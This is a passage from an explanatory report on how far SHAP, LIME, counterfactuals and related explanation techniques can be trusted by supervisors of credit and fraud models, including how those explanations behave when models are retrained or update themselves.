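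Individual conditional expectation plots avoid this by drawing a separate line for each customer. In the example, the lines for four of the eight applicants would drop by 10 points, and the other four would drop by 30. Lines that are not parallel indicate an interaction, so a validator could discover the special penalty for low income with high debt without knowing where to look. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention these plots only briefly, but for this model they would be more informative than SHAP.

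Accumulated local effects plots avoid relying on unrealistic customers, such as a student with a banker's salary. For each narrow band of incomes, say £30,000 to £31,000, the software takes only the people whose incomes fall in that band. It calculates how much each person's score would change between the bottom and the top of the band, averages these changes, and adds up the averages from band to band. With bands of this width, the calculation never moves anyone's income by more than £1,000.

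Plots like these partly answer the supervisor's question about a recession. If everyone in the eight rows had a new job, the average score would be only 5 points lower than if nobody did, and no decision would change. The supervisor would learn that a wave of job changes lowers the model's scores only slightly, but not whether such a small drop is justified.

### Which techniques firms use

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, that the Bank carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms using AI, 81% used some explainability method. The most popular were feature importance (72%), which is a general ranking of the inputs, and SHAP (64%). More than half of firms used three or more methods.

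The 81% is much higher than the share in the Cambridge survey, where half of firms reported using such methods, but the Cambridge respondents included relatively many small firms from around the world. Neither figure measures how many of its models a firm explains. A bank that applies SHAP to its credit scores but uses no such method for its fraud alerts would count as a user.

SHAP is probably popular partly because one version of it, Tree SHAP, is designed for the kind of model that firms prefer. Gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, made up 32% of AI applications in the UK survey, more than three times the share of any other type.

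Firms can also have these tools without fully understanding their models. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 46% said they only partially understood the AI technologies they used, and 34% said they understood them completely. The Bank of England attributes the partial understanding largely to models from outside suppliers, which accounted for a third of applications.

AI adoption rose from 75% in 2024 to 86% in the survey's fourth edition, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. The Bank of England published that edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026.

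### Testing explanations against a known answer

With real loans, nobody knows for certain which inputs matter most, so an explanation can't be checked against a known answer. Alonso and Carbó therefore generated 250 synthetic datasets of 50,000 to 150,000 observations each, meant to resemble credit records, and set how strongly each input was related to default.

They did this mainly by controlling how much each input's values overlapped between defaulters and reliable borrowers. If both groups have the same spread of incomes, income is useless for telling them apart, and it becomes more useful as the overlap shrinks. They weakened some inputs further by adding noise, moving values around and deleting others. On each dataset they trained a gradient-boosting model called XGBoost and a neural network with four hidden layers. They then ranked the inputs using SHAP and permutation importance,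 and compared these rankings with the true one.

Their measure of agreement goes up to 1 for identical rankings. They calculated it once for the ranking as a whole and once with about three-quarters of the weight on the ten most important inputs, which they thought a supervisor would care about most. These are the averages over the 250 datasets:

| Model and part of the ranking | SHAP | Permutation importance |
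| --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost, whole ranking | 0.897 | 0.861 |
| XGBoost, mainly top ten | 0.663 | 0.564 |
| Neural network, whole ranking | 0.840 | 0.836 |
| Neural network, mainly top ten | 0.558 | 0.555 |

SHAP clearly outperformed permutation importance for XGBoost. For the neural network, the difference was too small to rule out chance. The scores for the whole ranking are high partly because two complete lists of the same inputs always match by the end, so even a random order would score fairly well. The top-ten scores are more informative because a random order of 76 inputs would average less than 0.2. By that measure, both techniques found real information, though they were far from perfect.

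SHAP's agreement with the true top inputs also varied widely across the XGBoost datasets, from 0.34 to 0.87. In one dataset with 76 inputs, SHAP correctly identified the most important input but ranked the true second and third 10th and 15th. In the 40-input example in Alonso Robisco and Carbo's shorter account, it ranked the true second and third 3rd and 8th. A lender required to state its main reasons for refusals could leave out an important one if it relied on such a ranking.

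Alonso and Carbó conclude that the techniques interpret the data reasonably well, considering how difficult they had made the task. That seems fair for rankings of inputs across the whole model, but their datasets were easier than real ones in two respects. Correlations between inputs ranged from −10% to 10%, far weaker than in most loan books, which helps because both techniques assume that inputs are independent. Alonso and Carbó also set each input's relation to default separately, so they did not plant any combinations, such as low income with high debt, which make attribution hard. The shorter account describes a later design with stronger correlations, averaging 0.4 among the ten most important inputs in its example.

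The study's scores also depend on how well each model learned the data, not only on how faithfully the explanations describe the model. Explanations are scored against the true ranking, which describes how the data relate to default. If the neural network had failed to learn that an input mattered, a perfectly accurate explanation of the network would rank that input low, and the study would count this as a mistake. XGBoost predicted default better than the network in all 250 datasets, and its explanations also scored better, as one would expect if some of the errors came from the models rather than the explanations.

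Uddin and Aziz tested fidelity more directly, on 590,540 real online transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. They checked whether the inputs that an explanation ranked highest were enough to reproduce the model's prediction, and whether removing them changed it. These checks don't require knowing which transactions were actually fraudulent. For one type of neural network, SHAP's five top-ranked inputs did hardly better than inputs picked at random. The explanations of XGBoost were more faithful than those of another network. Both studies give a supervisor grounds to ask for evidence about the lender's own type of model before relying on SHAP's general reputation.

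## What these techniques cannot prove to a supervisor

The refused applicant's Shapley values were −20 for low income, −20 for high debt and −5 for the new job. These values depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. The reference applicant used so far had none of these three features and scored 60. If the lender instead picks a reference applicant who has high debt and scores 50, the value for debt becomes zero because both applicants have high debt. Low income gets −30, because it lowers an indebted applicant's score from 50 to 20, and the new job still gets −5.

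| Reference applicant | Their score | Low income | High debt | New job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of the three differences | 60 | −20 | −20 | −5 |
| High debt | 50 | −30 | 0 | −5 |
| Low income | 50 | 0 | −30 | −5 |
| Low income and high debt | 20 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

Every row adds up to the gap between the reference applicant's score and 15, and none contains a mistake. A supervisor could fairly reject the last row, because the lender would refuse that reference applicant too. The other three reference applicants would all get the loan. Depending on which of them the lender picks, the refusal is mostly about income, mostly about debt, or about both equally.

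Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give an even smaller example, a model that multiplies two inputs. If both inputs are 1, the output is 1. When we compare this with a case where both are 0, each input gets half the credit, but when we compare it with a case where only the second is 0, the second gets all of it. They conclude that the two attributions answer different questions. The lender's case also involves two different questions, both reasonable. The first row of the table explains why the applicant did worse than a very safe borrower, and the second explains why they did worse than someone with similar debts who got a loan.

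In practice, SHAP software usually compares an applicant with many people and averages the results. If half of them resembled the first reference applicant and half the second, income would get −25, debt −10 and the new job −5. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that data of this kind rarely contain a neutral reference point, but *RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice of reference data hardly matters if they resemble the model's training data. A supervisor could therefore tell every lender to use its training data. That would make explanations easier to compare, but the reference data would still be chosen by convention, and an applicant who wanted a comparison with other indebted people would need a separate calculation.

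### When the firm and the examiner want different things

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this freedom of choice makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for many legal purposes. It distinguishes cooperative situations, such as a developer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, in which the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests. Its standard example of an adversarial situation is a refused loan. The bank knows that the applicant might use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it has no incentive to offer one that would help.

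An explanation from a party with opposed interests can still be useful if it can be checked, as a court can check a witness's testimony against other evidence. Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations of a complicated model lack this safeguard, because there is no unique true reason for the model's decision that an outsider could compare them with. The firm chooses the explanation technique, its settings, the reference data, and which of several models to use when they predict about equally well. It can therefore pick a plausible explanation that suits it without making a false calculation. Researchers have also shown that firms can deliberately make explanations misleading.

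Bordt and colleagues draw some of their evidence from the German Credit dataset, a standard set of records on 1,000 loan applicants. With an ordinary black-box model, every applicant had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. They also trained a gradient-boosting model, which was right 76% of the time, and a logistic regression, a much simpler model, which was right 74% of the time. For a typical applicant who got the same decision from both, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the gradient-boosting model also worked for the logistic regression. A lender's choice between two similarly accurate models therefore also affects which explanations it can give applicants.

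In another experiment, on breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels. SHAP describes what a model does without measuring how accurate it is. A simple accuracy test would have caught the second model's failure, but the result is still a good reason not to accept a sensible-looking explanation as evidence that a model works.

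Even when there is no unique true explanation, some explanations are worse than others. The score of 35 that the lender's analysts got for the refused applicant was wrong. Bordt and colleagues accept that tests can rule out explanations that don't match the model. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Raidl, Bordt and colleagues, 2022), a summary for general readers, calls this consistency with the model a weak "sincerity". Such a test would reject the analysts' score but accept all four rows of the table.

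How far the argument applies to supervision depends on what the supervisor asks about. A bank loses money if its model misjudges who will repay, so the bank and its supervisor want much the same thing here. Their interests differ over discrimination and over how much capital the bank must hold. Bordt and colleagues also observe that an explainer has more reason to be truthful in a lasting relationship. A bank meets its supervisor year after year but may never hear from a refused applicant again, so the argument is stronger against refusal letters than against a bank's reports on credit losses.

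### What one explanation rules out

A more recent result applies even to a perfectly honest firm. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study what an explanation of one decision reveals about a model's other decisions. Let F be the set of models that the supervisor considers possible, f the lender's actual model and x₀ the refused applicant. Now define two smaller sets:

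P = the models g in F for which g(x₀) = f(x₀)

E = the models in P that also have the same explanation at x₀

P contains the models that remain possible once the supervisor knows the score, and E contains those that remain possible once the supervisor also knows the explanation. The explanation is informative if, for n other people drawn at random, there is a nonzero probability that some model in P could give them a combination of scores that no model in E could. This means it has to rule out something about how the model treats other people.

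Suppose the supervisor knew that a lender's model started at 60 and subtracted a fixed penalty for each of three differences. From a score of 15 alone, the supervisor could infer only that the three penalties add up to 45. The explanation "−20, −20, −5" would reveal each penalty, and so the scores of all other applicants. But it would be this informative only because the supervisor already knew that the model was simple.

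Günther and colleagues prove that common explanations stop being informative when F includes models of unlimited complexity. The gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as each input changes very slightly, is the easiest case to follow. The lender might report that the applicant's score rises by 1 point per extra £1,000 of income. If F contains all differentiable functions (roughly, all smooth curves), this rules out no possible scores for anyone else. Any model that gives the applicant the right score can be bent in a tiny region around the applicant until its slope matches the reported one. If the region is small enough, it contains none of the n other people, so their scores stay the same.

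Gradients become informative if the model's slopes have a maximum steepness and can't change too quickly from one applicant to the next. Limiting steepness alone is not enough, because the model's output could still rise and fall slightly around the applicant. Günther and colleagues also prove that gradients are informative for polynomials whose degree and coefficients are limited, but not for polynomials in general.

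How much a counterfactual proves depends on whether the lender can guarantee that it has found the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Suppose an applicant who earns £30,000 is told that £45,000 would have been enough. Without that guarantee, this shows only that the model would approve the same applicant at exactly £45,000. A sufficiently complicated model might still refuse them at £45,100. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual without the guarantee "weak" and prove that it is uninformative for continuous functions, differentiable functions and decision trees of any depth.

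Two kinds of extra knowledge make a counterfactual explanation more informative. One is a limit on the model's complexity. If the lender reports that the applicant would score 43 at £45,000, and the score never moves by more than 1 point per £1,000, then every income from £42,000 to £48,000 would reach the cut-off of 40. The other is a guarantee that no smaller change would work, which makes the explanation a strong counterfactual. The applicant then knows that the model would refuse them at any income between £30,000 and £45,000, however complicated it is. Most software gives no such guarantee, but a lender that can try every combination of inputs can provide one. Even a strong counterfactual doesn't show what happens at incomes above £45,000, which an applicant hoping for a raise would care about. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be informative without being useful.

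SHAP is likewise uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative once the depth is limited. Any real model has some limit, but it can be too large for this result to help lenders. A gradient-boosting model with 500 trees, each up to six questions deep, is equivalent to a single tree up to 3,000 questions deep. Under the theorem, SHAP is informative for such trees, but the proof relies on samples of around 2³⁰⁰⁰ people.

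The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more doesn't change them. However, they concern only what a supervisor can know for certain. A supervisor with 10,000 explanations might reasonably think that some models are very unlikely, even if none is impossible. Günther and colleagues leave that sort of probabilistic reasoning to future work. They also assume that the supervisor has only scores and explanations, and can't run the model.

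The theorems are one precise version of a broader conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for every case only if the model is already simple. Günther and colleagues have proved it for several popular techniques on tabular data (rows and columns, like loan records), with "useful" replaced by "informative". We don't yet know whether it holds for every possible technique or for other reasonable meanings of "useful".

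### Small changes, repeated runs and rival techniques

The theorems allow for models far stranger than any lender would build, so we should examine how explanations behave on models people have actually trained.

An early test came from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. For an input x with explanation e(x), they looked for the nearby input x′ that maximised

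‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

which is the change in the explanation divided by the change in the input. A large value means that two nearly identical cases have very different explanations. They found that most of the techniques they tested were not robust, and that those that work by altering the inputs, such as LIME and SHAP, tended to be less stable than those that use gradients. In one example with a photograph of a dog, an imperceptible change moved the model's confidence from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but altered the explanation almost completely.

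Instability in explanations sometimes comes from the model rather than the technique. If the lender's model counts debt as high above £20,000, two applicants with debts of £19,999 and £20,001 should get different explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this problem themselves, and suggest that someone debugging a model would want to see such jumps, whereas someone trying to understand what generally drives defaults would not.

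More recent tests give conflicting results on which technique is most stable. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), LIME was generally the most stable of three techniques under small changes to the inputs. In one group of accurate models, its average instability was 0.181, compared with 1.362 for Kernel SHAP. But *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), which tested whether a technique ranks the inputs consistently when rerun on the same case, found SHAP steadier than LIME. Stability also depends on the type of model. On the German Credit data, *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) gave LIME's explanations a stability score of 0.791 for a random forest and 0.636 for LightGBM, a popular kind of gradient boosting. A firm that calls its explanations "stable" therefore needs to specify what it changed and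 which model it used.

Rerunning the software on the same applicant is the most worrying of these tests, since nothing about the case has changed. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports five runs per case, across several datasets and types of model. Each run used a different random sample of 100 reference records, a sample size common in SHAP's own tutorials. With a neural network trained on the Give Me Some Credit dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the most important input differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs. With the same kind of network on the much smaller German Credit dataset, the leading input kept first place in about 96% of runs.

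The lender's example shows how this can happen. If half the people in the reference data have only high debt and half have only low income, income and debt each get −15 on average. But a random sample of 100 might contain 53 people with high debt and 47 with low income, which gives −15.9 for income and −14.1 for debt, and the next sample might reverse the order. The attributions barely change, but a letter that gave only the main reason would give a different one. Hwang and colleagues similarly found that attributions changed little by their measure, even where the rankings changed a lot.

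Lenders can reduce this randomness by using more reference records, but this takes more computing. Condensing the records into a few typical customers also makes the runs more consistent, but on Give Me Some Credit it often produced a different top three from the full training data, so consistent results were not necessarily right. For models made of decision trees, Tree SHAP can calculate exact values, but Sarpong and Commey point out that it has two versions, which give different values when inputs are correlated.

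The sizes of attributions can change even when the top-ranked inputs do not. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that grouping numerical inputs into bands, as a lender might do with incomes, changed the sizes of Kernel SHAP's attributions by up to 59 times the technique's own random variation. The top three inputs stayed the same. A supervisor who had asked for percentage contributions would therefore have received quite different figures after the grouping, though a list of the three main factors would not have shown any change.

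Different techniques can also give conflicting explanations of the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered this. They then compared six techniques in pairs, using a neural network trained on records of US criminal defendants. In 10 of the 15 pairs, the two techniques ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German Credit dataset. They also asked practitioners which of several conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either used a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite technique, or did not know.

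A newer credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs but ranked them quite differently. LIME's top input, whether the borrower owned their home, came eleventh in SHAP's ranking. This overlap may be good enough for a validator looking for inputs to investigate, but it is not good enough for a lender that has to list its main reasons in order.

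Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence than it looks. For the refused applicant, SHAP and LIME both rank income and debt joint first, with the new job far behind, but neither shows that the model has a special penalty for the two together.

### How an examiner can use explanations anyway

Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that someone who challenges a SHAP or LIME explanation is challenging only an approximation built by a separate system, not the model's reasoning. Leonelli considers an explanation that varies arbitrarily between similar cases worse than no explanation. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) also finds that LIME and counterfactuals are of limited value to people contesting a decision.

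These criticisms are strongest when the recipient has only the explanation. An examiner who can run the model is much better off. Bordt and colleagues argue that such an examiner no longer needs the firm's explanations at all, because testing the model directly is better. But nobody can test every possible applicant, and an explanation technique can help an examiner choose which few hundred to test.

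An examiner could use the ambiguity in the running example to check whether income interacts with debt. The examiner would run SHAP twice, first with the original reference applicant and then with the one who has high debt. Low income would get −20 the first time and −30 the second. If the model had only fixed penalties, the two figures would be equal, so the difference is a sign of an interaction. The examiner could then score four made-up applicants, with neither low income nor high debt, only low income, only high debt, and both, and get 60, 50, 50 and 20. This finding doesn't depend on SHAP, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. The examiner can then ask the lender for the repayment records that support deducting an extra 20 points when an applicant has both.

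Even critics of explanations accept that they have some uses. Bordt and colleagues consider them useful for debugging, but stress that the examiner, not the firm, should design the tests. Günther and colleagues call them a useful heuristic for debugging and exploring data, where an occasional false lead does little harm. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats them as signals to use alongside other checks. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024), Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg compare explanations to statistics that summarise a complicated function. An average income, for example, can be a sound statistic but unsuited to the question being asked. They complain that research papers seldom discuss what question an explanation answers.

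A supervisor can still find out for certain what the model would do in a specified case, for example whether the change described in a refusal letter would lead to approval. The lender reruns the model on that case, and the result does not depend on the choice of reference applicant.

It is easier to prove that a model uses an input than to prove that it doesn't. If changing only an applicant's sex changes the score, the model uses sex. If a thousand such tests show no change, the model might still use sex for a combination of inputs that nobody tried. A SHAP value of zero proves even less. In the second row of the table, debt has a SHAP value of zero, although the applicant would have got the loan without the high debt.

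The question "What was the main reason?" has a definite answer only after someone has chosen the comparison. A supervisor who needs a definite answer could specify the reference data and the technique in advance, and require several runs, as Hwang and colleagues recommend, so that a near tie between income and debt shows up as a tie. Firms could adapt Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist of the assumptions that researchers should report with any attribution.

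## What happens to explanations when the model updates itself

The hypothetical lender has so far used a locked model, so anyone could rerun the version that refused the applicant. Suppose it switches to a self-updating model, whose parameters change as new repayment records arrive, without a human decision each time. A few months after the refusal, low income and high debt always lower the score by 20 points each, and a new job lowers it by 5. The model no longer adds an extra penalty for combining low income with high debt, but each now counts twice as much on its own as it did before.

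| Differences from the reference applicant | Old score | New score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60 | 60 | Approve |
| A (low income) | 50 | 40 | Approve |
| B (high debt) | 50 | 40 | Approve |
| C (new job) | 55 | 55 | Approve |
| A and B | 20 | 20 | Refuse |
| A and C | 45 | 35 | Approve, now refuse |
| B and C | 45 | 35 | Approve, now refuse |
| A, B and C | 15 | 15 | Refuse |

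The refused applicant still scores 15, and their Shapley values compared with the original reference applicant are still −20, −20 and −5. A supervisor who looked only at these numbers would conclude that nothing had happened. But if the lender told the applicant in the refusal letter that a higher income would be enough, that is now wrong. With a good income, they would score 35 under the new model, down from 45 under the old one. They now have to remove two of the three differences to get the loan.

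SHAP doesn't show the change because it averaged the old penalties for low income, 10 and 30 points, to get 20, and the new penalty is always 20. Using the reference applicant with high debt would show it, because the value for low income would go from −30 to −20.

### One borrower at a time

A common way to update a model during use is online gradient descent. Each time the lender learns how a loan turned out, the software adjusts the parameters slightly:

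θ_new = θ_old − η × ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the parameters and L for the loss, which measures how wrong the model was about this borrower. The gradient ∇L is the rate at which the loss grows as each parameter increases, so subtracting it from the parameters reduces the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

The lender's updated model has four parameters: a starting score of 60 and effects of −20, −20 and −5. Suppose the target score is 100 for borrowers who repay and 0 for those who default, and the loss is half the squared gap between score and target. Every parameter that contributed to the borrower's score then moves by η times the gap. Here η is 0.1, which is unrealistically large but keeps the numbers readable.

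A borrower whose only difference is high debt has a score of 40 and defaults. The gap is 40, so the starting score falls by 4 to 56, and the effect of high debt goes from −20 to −24. The lower starting score affects every later applicant. An applicant whose only difference is low income would have scored 40 the day before and got the loan. Now they score 36, and the lender refuses the loan.

If this applicant asked what had changed, the lender could truthfully answer that a stranger with high debt had defaulted. This is a cause but hardly a reason, because nobody at the lender judged that the default was relevant to people with low incomes and little debt. The lender can defend its procedure, including the learning rate and the data it chose, but it never decided on this particular change. With thousands of borrowers, it could not single out one cause. Each step depends on where the earlier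 steps left the parameters, so dividing a change among borrowers is as arbitrary as dividing the refused applicant's 45 points among three inputs.

The order of the data matters for the same reason. Suppose that after the default, a borrower with none of the three differences repays. This borrower's score is now 56, which is 44 below the target, so the starting score rises by 4.4 to 60.4. The applicant with only a low income would score 40.4 and get the loan. If the repayment had come before the default, the starting score would have risen to 64 and then fallen to 59.6, and the same applicant would score 39.6 and be refused.

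Two branches of the lender could therefore start with the same model, receive the same two records in a different order, and reach opposite decisions about one person. Hatherley uses "synchronic variation" for differences between copies at different sites and "diachronic evolution" for changes in one system over time. Copies stay identical if the firm updates the model centrally and sends the result to every site, but diverge if each site updates its own copy on local data, as a hospital might do to suit its patients.

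### Why firms update, and how often

Firms update their models because of drift. Formally, drift occurs when the joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y differs between two times:

P₁(X, Y) ≠ P₂(X, Y)

In a recession, more applicants may have new jobs, which changes the distribution of the inputs. People in new jobs may also become more likely to default, which changes the relation between inputs and outcomes. Hatherley mentions some mundane causes of such changes: a hospital replacing its record-keeping software, a neighbourhood becoming wealthier, and a celebrity's diagnosis prompting many more people to get tested for a rare condition.

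A firm can explain drift without explaining its model. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, train a separate model to predict whether a record comes from before or after the change, then apply standard explanation techniques to that model. If the new model relied heavily on job length, the lender would learn that job length had changed among its applicants. This would help a supervisor judge whether an update was needed, but would not show how the credit model responded.

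Hatherley distinguishes three approaches to updating. In conventional updating, a firm retrains its model occasionally, when someone notices a problem or an audit finds one. In dynamic updating, the firm monitors performance all the time but still carries out each update as a separate operation. In continuous updating, new data constantly feed back into the model to improve it as well as maintain it. The invented lender now updates continuously.

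Banks rarely use self-updating models in lending. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) grew out of discussions with banks in a working group convened under a US banking regulator. It describes banks as developing underwriting models through offline learning, which produces locked models. Continuously updated models are not widely used because of concerns that the risks "cannot be effectively managed for this use case". Fixed versions give a bank time to see what has changed in the data and to validate the new model before using it. *Top five ways lenders are embracing machine learning*, by Zest AI, which sells lending models, also describes underwriting models as trained and then locked.

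Neither source gives a count, and FinRegLab mainly reflects large banks that build their own models. FinRegLab does not rule out legitimate uses for continuous updating elsewhere. Rapid updating also helps lending less than it might help fraud detection, because a lender can wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Regulators can approve some kinds of change to medical devices in advance.

Scheduled retraining at least ensures that someone decides whether to release each version. But that person approves or rejects the version as a whole, probably based on its overall accuracy, and may not know that it reverses the advice in old refusal letters. Most of the difficulties below therefore affect ordinary retrained models as well as self-updating ones.

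### Update opacity

Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where experts who inspect a model cannot say why the current version gives a different output for the same input than a previous version did. This differs from not understanding how the training data led to the parameters, and from not understanding the current version's output, which a firm can try to explain without knowing that an earlier version existed.

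The invented lender's staff can see how their model changed, because both versions fit in a short table, but it is harder to tell why it changed. People with only a low income or only high debt may have begun to default more often, in which case the old refusal letter was sound when the lender sent it. Or the old model may have been trained on too few records of such people and been too generous to them all along, in which case the letter rested on a mistake. Comparing the two versions can't show which explanation is right, but checking the repayment records might.

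Updates can also make the model harder for staff to work with. A credit officer learns from experience when to trust the scores. Hatherley reports that in experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2019), updates disrupted this kind of knowledge, and the people and the model together performed much worse until the people had adjusted. Staff could take longer to adjust if they don't know what an update has changed. They may also defer to the new version just because it is new, although an update that improves accuracy on average can still make some decisions worse.

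Human experts also change their minds, and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley accepts that such changes can do harm, citing the frequently revised advice on protective equipment that left doctors confused and distrustful early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But small updates to a model can change its outputs dramatically, and one model can affect millions of decisions at once. On the other hand, a firm that has kept its old model can run both versions on the same thousand applicants and list every difference, which it can't do with a loan officer whose opinions have changed since last year.

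### Counterfactuals on a moving boundary

The numbers in the refusal letter were invented, but the same kind of broken promise occurs elsewhere. Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, tested how long counterfactuals last when a model keeps learning. They used three standard artificial data streams in which the right classification gradually shifts. In one, Rotating Hyperplane, the boundary between the two classes rotates.

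For each stream, they trained a model on 1,000 samples and generated initial counterfactuals with RobX, a technique designed to make counterfactuals survive changes to the model. They then updated the model as 2,000 more samples arrived. They did this with both an online logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as a scorecard does, and an adaptive Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that changes as it receives data.

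One set of counterfactuals stayed frozen, while software repaired others as the model changed. Every ten samples, the software checked for counterfactuals that no longer worked, or that the model classified as desired with less than 60% confidence. One version moved these towards recent cases of the desired class. The other used a simple local model, as LIME does, to estimate which direction would raise the model's confidence, and moved them that way. It also occasionally moved counterfactuals towards recent cases. Both versions pulled each counterfactual back towards the original case so that it would not require needlessly large changes.

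The table gives the share of counterfactuals that worked on the final model, averaged over five repeats. It leaves out cases where the updated model already gave the original input the desired result.

| Stream and model | Frozen | Repaired using recent cases | Repaired using confidence | New RobX counterfactuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotating Hyperplane, regression | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
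| Rotating Hyperplane, tree | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Sine, regression | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sine, tree | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| SEA, regression | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SEA, tree | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

About two-thirds of the frozen counterfactuals had failed by the end on Rotating Hyperplane, though the result for the tree varied widely between repeats. Almost none had failed on SEA. How quickly they fail therefore depends on how the world changes, which a lender can't know in advance. It also depends on the technique that first generated them. Frozen counterfactuals from Growing Spheres, which looks for a nearby change that works without trying to make it last, did lose validity on SEA.

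Repair kept nearly all the counterfactuals valid but made them require larger changes to the original case. For the regression on Rotating Hyperplane, the repaired counterfactuals were an average distance of 0.57 from the original case. Two simpler techniques, run from scratch on the final model, found valid counterfactuals at 0.28 and 0.29. But these were less typical of the desired class. Only about half of the recent cases nearest to them belonged to that class, compared with 92% to 100% for the repaired ones.

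Computing time would hardly deter a lender. With the tree on Rotating Hyperplane, 200 rounds of repair took under three seconds, while generating new counterfactuals once with RobX took more than eight seconds. Picking the nearest suitable case took about a twentieth of a second for eight rounds.

Repair helps the lender more than the applicant. It would change the refused applicant's explanation from "a higher income" to something like "a higher income and less debt". This correctly describes the new model but does little for someone who has spent the past year finding better-paid work. Kostrzewa and colleagues call their study a proof of concept because it used artificial data with few inputs and gradual drift. Its failure rates are a reason to check old letters, but they don't estimate how many are wrong.

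### Attributions in fraud detection

Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, used real transactions instead, from the same fraud dataset that Uddin and Aziz used to test SHAP. Ozechi trained an Isolation Forest on the earliest 60% of the transactions and divided the rest into four consecutive windows of 59,054 each. An Isolation Forest splits the data at random and flags transactions that take few splits to separate from the rest. Ozechi explained the model's scores with ExIFFI, a feature attribution technique.

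Between 54% and 70% of the 376 inputs had changed significantly from the training period, depending on the window. Two tests found no sign that the relation between the inputs and fraud had changed. The experiment therefore involves a milder kind of drift than the artificial streams do.

To measure fidelity, Ozechi replaced the five inputs that an explanation ranked highest with typical values and recorded how much the model's score changed. A larger change suggests that the model does rely on those inputs. One model stayed fixed, and four others were each trained on a single window. Fidelity was 3.5% to 10.7% lower in the last window than in the first for all five models. It fell by 9.1% for the fixed model, so explanations can get worse even when the model isn't updated.

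Fidelity may have fallen because later transactions were harder to explain, not because the explanations became outdated. Even the model trained on the last window had 5.6% lower fidelity there than in the first window. Fraud detection deteriorated over the same period, so the experiment doesn't show that fidelity can fall while a model still performs well, as Ozechi acknowledges.

Ozechi also tested updates more directly. For each window, Ozechi retrained the model on all the data up to that point and checked whether the inputs picked out by the fixed model's explanations still mattered to the new one. The middle columns show how much the new model's score changed when five inputs were replaced.

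| Window | Chosen by new explanation | Chosen by old explanation | Chosen at random | Old as share of new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.6% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 75% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 72% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 77% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 72% |

The old explanations kept about three-quarters of the fidelity of new ones, and the gap did not widen over time, so they would still help someone investigating a suspicious transaction. But even the top five inputs in the new explanations moved the score by only about 4%, because the model spread its reliance over some 200 inputs. A list of five main reasons would therefore explain little for either version.

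Old counterfactuals fared worse on Rotating Hyperplane than old attributions did on the fraud data. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but the running example gives a reason to expect counterfactuals to do worse. A counterfactual specifies which side of a cut-off someone will be on, and a small update can make that false. A ranking of inputs is less precise, so more of it stays correct after an update.

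### Training choices that keep explanations stable

A lender can also train its model in a way that makes the next version's explanations likely to resemble the current ones. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, worked out which choices help. They considered a model with parameters θ₁, trained on data D₁, which a firm then trains further on slightly different data D₂ to get parameters θ₂. Under certain assumptions, they proved that

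‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √( K × d(D₁, D₂) / γ ) + C

The left side is the distance between the old and new parameters. On the right, d measures how much the data have changed, K measures how sharply the old model responds to small changes in its inputs, and C is a small constant. γ is the strength of weight decay, which adds a penalty for large parameters to the loss. This penalty pulls the parameters of every version towards zero, and so towards each other. Making γ four times larger halves the square root.

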